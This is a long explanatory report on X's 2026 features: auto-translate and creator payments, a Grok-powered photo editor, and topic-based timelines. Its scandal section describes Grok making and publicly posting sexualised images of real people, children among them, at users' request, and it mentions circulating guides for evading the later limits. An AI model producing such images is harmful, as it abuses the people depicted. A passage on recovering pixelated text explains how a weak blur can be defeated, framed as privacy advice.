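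Translation may have contributed to the gap by spreading only the French posts that suited a foreign audience. But the figures compare two languages in the same week, and the gap could just as well come from English-speaking commentators who wrote their own posts about France without reading any French ones. Separating the two explanations would require tracing the English claims to their sources, or comparing similar unrest before and after April 2026.

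### Paying for foreign views

X shares revenue with creators based partly on how many views their posts get. The change Bier announced on 25 March 2026 would have given more weight to views from a creator's home region. That region included the creator's own country, neighbouring countries and "people who speak your language", according to Net Influencer's *Elon Musk Halts X Plan to Prioritize Local Impressions*. Social Media Today quotes Bier as hoping to discourage "gaming the attention of U.S. or Japanese accounts". Creators and networks of bots were targeting those two countries because attention there is worth more, according to the Nigerian trade publication Marketing Edge.

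Creators in small countries objected that they had few local users to earn from. Bier told one of them to write about daily life in Portugal. He added that people abroad could keep discussing American politics, but "We just won't send money overseas for that content", according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026). Within hours, Musk said X would "pause" the change until it had considered the matter further. By the worldwide launch of auto-translate in April, Social Media Today was describing the change as cancelled.

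The new rule would have started on 26 March, the day of the bacon drawing. Had it gone ahead, a Japanese artist in the payment programme would have earned less from an American viewing the drawing than from a reader in Japan. Bier had planned the change for the same fortnight that X began producing far more foreign views.

Auto-translate lets people who are openly foreign profit from those views without writing in English. A Brazilian can write in Portuguese about Brazilian life or Donald Trump, and X will translate the post for readers in Ohio. While the pause lasts, the Ohio views carry no regional penalty. A person pretending to be American still has to write in English, because X would label the post as translated.

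Automatic translation could improve what people post. Before it, the surest way for a foreigner to earn American views was to write about American subjects. The barbecue posts showed that Americans will also read about a restaurant in Sasebo. When Bier launched auto-translate worldwide, he urged people to share their own culture and "make your country the next big trend". But in the French case, creators presented events at home in whatever way a foreign political audience liked best. Bier's rule would have reduced payments for both kinds of post, because it depended on the reader's location, regardless of the post's quality.

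### What X has published about use

Bier called the feature the largest cultural exchange in history. His launch statements didn't include the number of translated posts or the share of views from readers of another language, either of which would have helped test that claim. SpaceX's share-sale filing reports user growth only through March, so almost all of that growth came before these events.

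A later rise in foreign or hostile replies would not prove that translation caused it, either, because X was changing its recommendations along with its translations, and the World Cup then gave people around the world a shared subject to argue about.

X could test the effect of translation by leaving auto-translate off for a random 1% of users while recommending posts to them as before. If the people with translation followed or blocked more foreign accounts than that group, translation would be the likely cause. To measure the combined effect of translation and the feed changes, X would need another random group with auto-translate off and feeds kept as they were before March. These tests would still miss some effects on authors. The man who posted in Spanish could have kept the old settings and still woken up to the same crowd, because other users had the new ones.

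## How the photo editor works

The photo editor opens in the post composer, so people can alter a photo and publish it without leaving X. They use it while writing a post, whereas translation changes how a post reads after it is published.

A screenshot in *X releases a new Photo Editor on iOS* shows icons for going back, cropping, adding text, drawing, blurring and saving. Someone selling a bicycle could crop a photo of it, write the price on it, circle the new saddle and blur the number plate of a car in the background. The blur screen is labelled "Draw blur", which suggests that users paint the blur on with a finger. Before April, the app offered little beyond cropping, simple filters and stickers, and people often used stickers to hide parts of a photo.

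With "Edit with words", a user can type "remove the car", and Grok returns a new version of the photo. In Bier's demonstration video, the request was "Exhibit this painting in a museum", according to The Bridge Chronicle's *X unveils Grok-powered photo editor for editing images with text commands*. Grok made the picture appear to hang in a museum, and the user then blurred the faces of the people in it. iPhone in Canada's *X Launches New AI Photo Editor on iOS* (2026) gives the example of asking Grok to make the background look like a sunset.

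The drawing and blur tools change only the parts of the photo the user touches, while Grok can change any part, including parts the user didn't mention.

### Who can use the AI edit

Anyone with the editor can crop and draw, but it is unclear whether everyone can use Grok in it. Since January 2026, X had let only paying subscribers generate or edit images through Grok's replies. It had previously offered both for free, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

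That restriction was still in place when the editor launched, and Engadget mentioned it in its report. Neither Engadget nor the other outlets that covered the launch reported a subscription requirement or a daily limit for "Edit with words". X may have applied the January rule to the editor, or it may have considered a tool for people's own unpublished photos less risky than one that worked on strangers' posts. The difference in risk is smaller than it looks, though, because nothing obvious stops someone from saving a stranger's photo and opening it in the editor.

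### How a model edits a photo from a sentence

A digital photo is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for its amounts of red, green and blue, so a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million. That is too many for a model to handle one at a time, so image models first compress the photo, typically by turning each small patch into a short code. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, this photo becomes 4,096 codes. These sizes are common, but xAI may use others. The software also turns the typed request into numbers, as a language model does with any text.

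The model then receives the photo and the prompt together. xAI's *Image Editing* (2026), a guide for outside developers, describes this arrangement, in which the developer sends a source image with a prompt and the model returns an edited image. The model generates a whole new picture rather than moving things around in the old one.

There are two main ways to generate the picture. An autoregressive model works like a language model, producing one piece of the image after another. If the pieces are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the model picks each one using

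P(*z*ᵢ | *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁, photo, request),

the probability of the next piece given all the pieces so far, the original photo and the request. In the museum example, the photo makes it likely that the pieces inside the frame will match the painting. The request makes it likely that the pieces around it will look like a gallery wall. It doesn't specify the colour of the wall, the frame or the lighting, so the model fills these in with whatever was common in its training pictures.

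A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. It starts from random noise, like television static, and removes the noise in steps until an image appears. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a recent editor of this type. During training, engineers mix real pictures with noise in known proportions, and the model learns which way to change the mixture to bring it closer to the picture. When the model edits a photo, the original and the user's request guide every step. Most AI image editors use diffusion, according to LLM Stats' *Best AI Image Editor*, while OpenAI's GPT-Image family generates pictures piece by piece.

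With either method, the model has to reproduce the parts that should stay the same. It has learned to do this well, but nothing guarantees an exact copy, and compressing the photo may already have removed some fine detail. Small print and distant faces are especially likely to change. If the woman asks Grok to remove the car, a scratch on her bicycle might disappear too, and the buyer could fairly complain.

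OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns developers that repeated edits can change details they meant to keep, even with one of the best models available. If part of a picture must stay identical, OpenAI advises pasting the approved edit into the original. For each pixel, this amounts to

final = *m* × edited + (1 − *m*) × original,

where *m* is 1 inside the area to be changed and 0 outside it. The scratch then survives because its pixels come straight from the original photo.

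xAI has since added tools to Grok's own apps that aim at the same problem. With a "magic wand", users point at a region, and the model edits it and "leaves the rest untouched", according to xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026). The April reports describe nothing similar in X's editor, where the typed sentence seems to be the only way to tell Grok what to change.

xAI's guide also encourages developers to chain edits, using each result as the input for the next. This is convenient, but small unwanted changes can build up. A user who doesn't like the third version of a photo will often do better to return to the original and write one fuller request.

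### Which xAI model does the editing

X has not named the model behind "Edit with words", but xAI has published a fair amount about the models it could be using.

The best-documented image model is Aurora, from December 2024. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) calls it an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network". A mixture-of-experts network has many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each piece of output, which saves computing power. xAI trained Aurora to predict the next piece of text or image, using billions of examples from the internet that mixed the two. Aurora could also take a user's picture as input. xAI's example was a photo of a cat with the request "Make the cat anime style".

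Aurora was probably out of date by the time the editor launched. xAI's *Release Notes* list a "revamped" image generator in January 2026, so the editor most likely used that version, called Grok Imagine Image, in April. A higher-quality version followed in May, and xAI released its current model, Imagine Image 2.0, in August. xAI announced Image 2.0 for the Grok website and apps but didn't mention X's photo editor or disclose whether the model is autoregressive, like Aurora, or uses diffusion.

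X could have switched the editor to Image 2.0 since then, though cost may be a reason not to. According to Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, outside developers pay xAI $60 per 1,000 images for Image 2.0 and $20 for the January model. X's own costs will differ, but the model with the lower price is probably also cheaper to run. xAI retired the May version on 2 November and kept the January one available.

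### How xAI's models rank

Two independent sites, Arena and Artificial Analysis, rank image-editing models by asking people which results they prefer. Voters see edits of the same photo, made from the same instruction by different models, and choose the better one without knowing which model made it. Each model gets a rating, on a scale that began in chess. If two models' ratings differ by *d* points, the usual formula predicts that the higher-rated one will win a share of

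1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their direct comparisons. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Ranking | Top model's rating | Best xAI model's rating and place | Predicted wins for the top model over xAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 26 March 2026 | 1,398 | 1,338, sixth | 59% |
| Arena, 16 November 2026 | 1,519 | 1,437, seventh | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 or later | 1,181 | 1,106, tenth | 61% |

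OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads both of the later rankings. Its lead over xAI's Image 2.0 is modest, since people would still prefer Image 2.0's edit almost four times in ten. Several models have nearly the same rating as Image 2.0, so Artificial Analysis gives its rank as a range, from seventh to thirteenth.

When xAI released Image 2.0 on 7 August, it advertised the model as second in the world for image editing, citing Arena. By November the model had fallen to seventh, but five of the six models above it seem to have come out after xAI's announcement, so the fall doesn't mean the model got worse.

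If X's editor still runs the January model, these figures overstate its performance. Artificial Analysis ranks that model 19th of 79, with a rating of 1,069, so the top-ranked model should win about 66% of comparisons against it.

The votes measure which picture people like better, whether because the model followed the instruction, left the rest of the photo alone or made a more attractive image. Someone comparing two versions of the bicycle photo could easily choose the one with nicer light and not notice that the scratch is gone, so the rankings are only a rough guide for a person who wants to post an honest photo. The rankings also come from testing the models directly, and X may run the same model at a lower quality setting to save money or time.

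### Whether an edited photo carries a mark

There are several possible ways to show readers that AI has altered a photo. X can show a label on the post. The image can carry a watermark, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern in the pixels. The file can also contain an origin record, which lists the camera or software that produced it. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

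In early 2026 X introduced a "Made with AI" label that users can switch on when they post. It then began adding the label to some images automatically. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) tested this in March by uploading three AI-generated images, one each from Grok, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT. X labelled only the ChatGPT image.

The Grok image had no C2PA record, so X's software could not have recognised it that way. But the Gemini image came from a service that supports C2PA, and X missed it too. Other users reported labels on Gemini images, and even on pictures made without AI. Roboin concluded that C2PA may be a factor, but that X very likely uses its own system or criteria to apply the label. Authors could remove a label they had added themselves but not one that X had added. The test used only three images, so it cannot show how often X's labelling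 is wrong.

It also came two weeks before the editor and used finished files. X could automatically label every post made with "Edit with words" without having to detect anything, because its own app sends the photo to Grok. The launch reports don't say whether it does.

Sources disagree about whether images made with Grok carry watermarks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), which compares AI companies, lists "None found" for xAI's images. A few months later, BuzzInContent, a marketing news site, wrote that X already put watermarks on images made with Grok. X may have added them between the two reports, or the reports may be describing different things. If the watermark is a visible logo in a corner, a user could crop it out in the photo editor.

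OpenAI notes that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can strip out origin records too. Images from ChatGPT therefore carry both a C2PA record and SynthID, a hidden watermark developed by Google.

Even with perfect detection, X would have to decide which edits deserve a label. Meta tried "Made with AI" labels on Instagram in 2024, and photographers complained when they appeared on pictures that had only been cropped or lightly retouched in Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces 'Manipulated Media' Label on X Images* (2026). Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". X has a separate "Manipulated media" warning, introduced in January 2026, for images meant to mislead. It is unlikely to apply to a painting in an imaginary museum, but it might apply to a street photo with a car removed if the photo were evidence in a parking dispute.

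### What the blur tool hides

iPhone in Canada recommends the blur for faces, number plates and sensitive documents. How well it protects them depends on what it does to the pixels, and descriptions of the tool vary. Bier called it a blur "to redact parts of the photo", while *X releases a new Photo Editor on iOS* also calls it a mosaic.

| Method | What happens to each pixel | What remains |
|---|---|---|
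| Blur | It becomes a weighted average of the pixels around it | A smeared version of the original |
| Mosaic | It takes the average colour of its square block | One colour per block |
| Solid cover | It becomes black, or another fixed colour | Only the size and position of the covered area |

A mosaic with blocks of 10 by 10 pixels replaces the 100 pixels in each block with their average colour, which still depends on what was underneath. For example, a block might contain part of a black digit on white paper, where black is 0 and white is 255. If the ink covers 18 of the 100 pixels, the average is 0.82 × 255, or about 209, a light grey. If it covers 42, the average is about 148, a much darker grey. A thin digit such as 1 therefore leaves a different trace from an 8.

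A 6 and a 9 contain about the same amount of ink. But if each digit is two blocks tall, the 6 usually has a darker lower block and the 9 a darker upper one.

Someone who knows or can guess the font can print every possible number, apply the same mosaic and look for the closest match, without reversing the averaging. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer can try in moments. A 16-digit card number has far too many to try as a whole, but if each digit sits in its own blocks, the attacker can work on one digit at a time, which takes 160 comparisons (10 for each of the 16 digits).

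Researchers have recovered both pixelated and blurred text in this general way. It works best on short printed text, because the font is regular and there are few possibilities. Poor image quality, heavy compression or blocks much larger than the letters make it harder. There is no short list of possible faces, so an AI tool that "sharpens" a blurred face may invent a plausible one that isn't the person's. Friends may still recognise the person from their clothes or from whoever is standing next to them.

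A solid cover is safer for card numbers, addresses and passwords. If every pixel becomes black, nothing is left to match. The cover must be completely opaque, since a semi-transparent pen can leave faint differences that someone can reveal by raising the contrast. X's drawing tool may be good enough if its line is opaque and the user covers the whole area.

Blurring part of a photo hides it from readers but may not hide it from X. A phone can blur a photo on its own, so X may receive only the finished version. But some apps start uploading a picture as soon as the user attaches it, to make posting faster, and the launch reports don't cover which method X uses. Testing the blur in airplane mode would show whether it works without a connection, but not whether the app uploads the original later. Checking that would require examining the data the app sends.

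"Edit with words" almost certainly sends the photo off the user's device, because image models of this quality normally run in data centres. In Bier's demonstration, the user asked for the museum first and blurred the faces afterwards, so Grok would have received the faces uncovered. Blurring first would avoid this, but Grok would then redraw the whole photo, including the blurred area, and might put a made-up face there. To keep something from both X and its readers, a user can cover it in another app before attaching the photo.

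### Google Photos had it first

Google added a similar function, "conversational editing", to Google Photos in September 2025, seven months before X did. Users ask Gemini to make changes such as adjusting a background. Engadget wrote that X's update brought its editor "much closer in capabilities" to dedicated photo apps of this kind. The technique was not new in April 2026, although Bier listed it among the features "unique to X".

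X's editor differs from Google Photos mainly in where the editing happens. Google Photos stores people's pictures, and many of the ones they edit there stay in the library. X's editor is one tap away from posting, which saves time but gives people less reason to compare the edited picture with the original.

Google was also ahead in recording AI edits. By March 2026, pictures altered with Magic Eraser, a Google Photos tool for removing unwanted objects, carried C2PA records, according to Roboin. Other software could read these records of the edit unless something had removed them from the file.

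## Sexualised images and the limits placed on Grok

Around the start of 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children, and Grok posted the images on X.

### Two designs for editing a photo

In the earlier design, users tagged Grok under someone's post, and Grok published the edited picture as a public reply. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had used it to generate a new image of her and posted that image publicly, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

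In the April editor, Grok returns the edit to the user, and nothing appears on X until they publish it from their own account.

This removes the dangers of editing in public. A stranger can't use the editor to make Grok post a humiliating picture directly beneath the original, where the victim's friends will see it. Other users don't see each result and get ideas for their own requests. Anyone who posts an abusive edit has to do it from their own account rather than through Grok's.

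But the editor still accepts a saved copy of a stranger's photo, and Grok has no obvious way to tell whether the person in it is the user, a friend who agreed or a classmate who doesn't know about it. The user could also share the result in a private chat instead of posting it on X, and the victim might not find out for months.

Private editing is also harder for outsiders to measure. Researchers could count the December and January images because a single account, Grok's, posted them publicly, but edits from the new editor are scattered across ordinary accounts.

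In January, 35 attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. That setting could work in the earlier design, because X knows whose post Grok is replying to. It would do little in the editor, because a screenshot of someone's post doesn't carry that person's settings.

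The editor did not replace the earlier design, which paying subscribers can still use within limits.

### The images of December and January

At first only premium subscribers could tag Grok to edit an image, but X opened image generation to everyone in December 2025, KQED reports. On 29 December X also added a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. People used Grok to alter images of women by undressing them, putting them in bikinis and placing them in sexual poses. Some chose victims for shock value. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January.

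Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts tagged Grok under a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab. She says Grok replied with pictures that showed her in lingerie, removed her hijab or added a racial slur to her forehead. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes her complaint, filed on 18 November, which no court has yet tested. She also alleges that when she reported the images, X hid them only from her. If so, a victim could easily have believed that X had removed them.

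### Estimates of the scale

Three groups analysed large numbers of the images Grok posted. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the non-profit AI Forensics, used images from the last week of December. The New York Times used two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify them as sexual or not, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published the newspaper's account among its committee documents. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled images from an 11-day period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

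| Study | Period | Images analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which suggests 1.8 million in all |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, which suggests 3 million in all; 0.5% were sexualised images of children, which suggests 23,000 in all |

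The totals are extrapolations. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period:

4,600,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000.

Because the count is only 101, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure is much more precise because it is based on 12,995 images in the sample, which gives a margin of error of only about 30,000 either way.

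Errors in classifying the images could matter more. CCDH's analysis was "AI-assisted", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 images as showing a sexualised child, that would add about 20 to the count of 101, unless a person caught the mistakes.

The Decoder reports the Times' total as 1.8 million images over nine days. That is 41% of about 4.4 million, so the Times seems to have applied the share it found in one week to a slightly longer period. Its total is lower than CCDH's partly because it counts only images of women.

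Bouchaud's 2% and CCDH's share for children, which is about a quarter as large, measure different things. Bouchaud counted people who appeared to be 18 or younger, which includes some adults, and the 2% is not limited to sexualised pictures.

These totals don't show how many people were victims, because one person could appear in dozens of images, and a picture alone doesn't show whether it was made from a photo of a real person or whether that person agreed. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, tried to count only nonconsensual images. Indicator reported that Copyleaks found roughly one a minute on 31 December in the stream it was watching, and called this estimate conservative. CCDH's estimate for all sexualised images works out at 190 a minute.

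Later writers have sometimes presented CCDH's estimates as more certain than they are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, so the true number could be lower. It also counts sexualised images of children, which do not meet the legal definition of abuse material in every country.

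X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget.

### What X restricted

X first limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. KQED dates this to 8 January and The Independent to 9 January. According to DW, X aimed to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, since subscribers provide payment details. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

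On 14 January X announced two more limits, which differ in reach:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users, including subscribers.
- X would stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. This covered both the Grok account and "Grok in X".

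News reports often treated X's two limits on Grok as one. In April, for example, Engadget wrote that X had removed Grok's ability to create images of real people in suggestive clothing. X had promised less than that, since the first limit covered only edits by the Grok account and the second did not apply in countries where such images are legal.

Musk blamed "user requests" and occasions when people hacked Grok's prompts with unexpected results, according to a news report reproduced by techyes (2026). The hacking explanation fits some cases but not the most common ones, in which people simply asked for a bikini and Grok complied.

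### Whether the limits held

On the day of the announcement, those reporters could still make revealing images of a person with a free account in the separate Grok app. TechSpot also mentioned reports that people could easily get around the new restriction. The test of the Grok app does not strictly contradict X's statement, which covered Grok on X, but it makes little difference to a victim which of the company's apps a stranger used.

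In June, five months later, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises the investigation and adds that guides to evading the limits were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports the same findings. The findings show that xAI had failed to clear such images from its own site, but they are weaker evidence that Grok was still making them, because some could have been old.

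Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, may have run a more systematic test. It planned to examine X and Grok on X in February and March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its public October update on the case includes no results from this test.

### Whether the limits apply in the photo editor

X does not appear to have said whether its January limits apply to "Edit with words". Bier's launch announcement listed what the editor could do but did not mention limits on images of people.

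X's January statement leaves it unclear whether its limits on Grok cover the photo editor, which came out three months later. The editor is arguably "Grok in X", but X used that phrase only for the limit that depends on local law. In describing the worldwide limit on edits, X mentioned only the Grok account.

X may still have put the same filters in the editor. Leaving them out three months after the scandal would have been reckless, and reusing an existing filter takes little work. The published tests of the limits don't cover the editor, so outsiders have little evidence of how well any filters there work. Researchers could test them fairly safely by using photos of themselves and recording which edits Grok refuses to make.

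### Lawsuits and investigations

By early December 2026, none of the main cases had produced a reported fine, settlement or ruling on whether the companies broke the law.

| Case | Allegation or question | Decided so far | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Tennessee teenagers against xAI, March 2026 | Someone used xAI's technology to turn real photos of them into sexual images | No reported ruling on the claims | Whether they can sue for a wider group, and the claims |
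| Four anonymous plaintiffs against xAI, in San José | Grok made sexualised images of them without consent | The case stays in California and goes ahead | Whether they can sue for a wider group, and the claims |
| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX, X Corp. and others, 23 November 2026 | The companies misled consumers about safety and left out safeguards | Nothing | The whole case |
| European Commission's investigation of X, 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Nothing | The decision and any fine |
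| Ofcom's investigation of X, 12 January 2026 | Whether X met its duties to protect users | Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children, without findings | Whether X met its duties on illegal content |

The teenagers' case concerns a separate app, not either of the two designs on X. They allege that xAI's model powered the app and that someone used it to make explicit images and videos of them (Huo, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, 2026). One of them learned of the pictures from an anonymous message in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three are still minors (Reuters, *Tennessee minors sue Musk's xAI, alleging Grok generated sexual images of them*, 2026). They want to represent thousands of others who were minors when the images were made of them. X's restrictions on the Grok account would not have helped them, because other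 companies' apps can use xAI's models without going through X.

The San José case is closer to what happened on X. Three of the four plaintiffs say Grok altered photos they had posted there in the first days of January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child, which he did not share on X.

So far the two sides have fought mainly over where to hold the trial. X's terms require users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI argued that the three X users had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI hadn't shown which of them saw which notice. In late September the judge refused to move or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

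Another proposed class action, from August, alleges that xAI trained Grok on abusive images it had produced (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). The same month, a Wyoming woman joined a suit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*).

xAI's own lawsuit in July shows where it thinks the blame belongs. It sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, its first case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company has a point that someone asked for every one of these pictures. In the earlier design, however, Grok both made the picture and published it from its own account. The April editor leaves publication to the user, which may help X in future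 cases, but Grok still makes the picture.

Virginia and Oregon blame the companies' choices for the sexualised images. In a complaint described by OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Virginia also calls X's January statements about the new limits misleading, because people could still make such images in the Grok app and on its website. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. In his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones accuses the company of having "prioritized growth and engagement over safety". The companies did not respond to a request for comment.

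California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and on 16 January ordered xAI to stop the creation and spread of the sexualised images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

The European Commission is investigating what X did before the scandal to find and reduce risks in its service, as required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission announced the case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), along with a wider inquiry into X's recommendations. An official said at the time that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

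Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. That seems right for the Grok account, which posts on X like any other, and even more so for an editor inside X's app.

The British regulator Ofcom said in February that the Online Safety Act limits its power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, so its case covers X but not xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026).

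In October Ofcom narrowed the case further to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X had fixed this. Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

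The governments of Malaysia and Indonesia responded most quickly, temporarily banning Grok in January. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for earlier breaches, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix them, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). In its share-sale filing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

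## How Custom Timelines sort posts by topic

In Custom Timelines, Grok identifies what each post is about, and X fills the feeds accordingly. Users see only the posts selected for a feed, so they can't look at Grok's work as they can with a translation or an edited photo.

### Pinning topics and snoozing them

In early March 2026 Bier announced a test of a "timeline filter". Tapping "For you" opened a menu where users could show or hide nine subjects, according to Roboin Blog's *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics* (2026). Most were as broad as sports or gaming, but one was "Iran Conflict". X at first offered the filter only to iOS users in the United States, Canada and 16 countries in or near the Middle East, so the filter may have been partly a way to follow or avoid posts about the conflict.

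In April, X released Custom Timelines for people who want to see more of a subject and, separately, Snooze Topics for people who want to see less of it. Tapping "For you" opens Snooze Topics. Biswas reports in *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed* that people can pin several topics and that the feeds include posts from accounts they don't follow.

A snooze lasts 24 hours. A screenshot in Roboin Blog's *What is X’s [Snooze Topics]?* (2026) shows that limit in the menu in April, and it was still there when the feature reached Android in July. Someone tired of politics therefore has to snooze it again every day. X's older controls for muting words and accounts are better for hiding something permanently, but muting "election" won't stop a post that uses "the vote" instead.

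Reports disagree on whether Custom Timelines were also available on the web at launch. Smartprix's *X rolls out Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics for Premium users* lists "iOS and web" for both features. According to The Tech Outlook's *New Custom Timelines feature introduced on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, Bier limited early access to Custom Timelines to Premium subscribers on iOS. Snooze Topics also worked on the web, again only for Premium subscribers. Smartprix seems to have applied the availability of Snooze Topics to both features.

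Pinning a topic adds a feed beside For You without changing For You, which was already different for every user. IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained* (2026) overstated the change when it told readers they could now drop the "one-size-fits-all" algorithm.

### Four ways to sort one post

A famous chef viewing a flat for sale might post a photo with the text "The agent talked like a robot, but look at this kitchen. $900,000! #design". Four sorting methods would put this post in four different feeds.

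| Method | What the software checks | Where the post goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag | The tag the author added | Design |
| Keyword | Whether the text contains a word such as "robot" | Robotics |
| Hand-picked accounts | Who wrote the post | Food, because the chef is on a list of food writers |
| Reading | What the post as a whole is about | Real estate |

Custom Timelines use the last method. A language model can use the agent, the price and the kitchen together to predict "real estate" as the most likely label, even though the post never mentions property.

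Sorting by hashtag or hand-picked list is cruder than using Grok's labels, but easier to understand. If a post appears in a design feed because of its hashtag, everyone can see why. A hand-picked list also keeps strangers out, and X still offers Lists, which show everything that chosen accounts post. Grok's labels come with no visible reason, so an engineer whose posts never reach the robotics feed has no way to find out why.

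The feeds select posts by personal interest as well as by topic label. X said that Grok analyses every post and that the feeds then take account of each person's interests, according to Social Media Today (2026), so two people who pin robotics will see different posts. X added that the feature "works even better when it's a topic you already engage with". This makes sense because the software can then learn from past likes and replies, but it also means the feeds are probably weakest for someone exploring a new subject. Ranking by past behaviour also works against Social Media Today's hope that the feeds would help people break out of their filter bubbles.

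These labels also identify a post's subject without indicating its attitude toward that subject. The Tech Outlook reports that Bier promised topics for religions within about two weeks of the launch. A Muslim who pins a feed on Islam may well hope to hear from other Muslims, but the feed could also include posts attacking Islam, since those are about Islam too. X could add a second label for hostility or rely on its ranking to place such posts lower for this reader. It has not explained how it handles the problem.

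### What the published code shows

On 15 May 2026, about three and a half weeks after the launch, X published an update to the code behind For You. The update included Grox, a set of programs that analyse the content of posts. In its overview of the code, X (2026) states that Grox is used to detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce policy.

Grox contains both classifiers and embedders, and either could sort posts by topic. A classifier assigns a label, for instance by using a language model to pick the subject that fits the chef's post. An embedder turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts on similar subjects. Software can then check whether the chef's numbers are close to those of known real estate posts. Comparing numbers this way usually takes less computation than running a language model, but it gives engineers less control over which posts a topic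 includes.

X's overview also mentions "Phoenix topics" as a new source of candidates, the posts X considers for a user's feed. Phoenix is the part of the code that finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and ranks all the candidates. Machine Learning At Scale, a technical newsletter, describes the new source as "topic-driven retrieval" and says the code loads a list of inferred topics along with other information about the user. X therefore seems to guess people's interests as well as letting them choose.

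Grox could label the posts for a topic feed, and Phoenix could fetch and rank them. But the overview describes For You, which has its own uses for topic labels, and doesn't mention Custom Timelines. The connection to the pinned feeds is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since X would have little reason to build a second system to label the same posts. The developer arasmehmet, who went through the repository, similarly warns that the released code as a whole contains strong clues about the feed but doesn't show exactly how everything connects in the live system.

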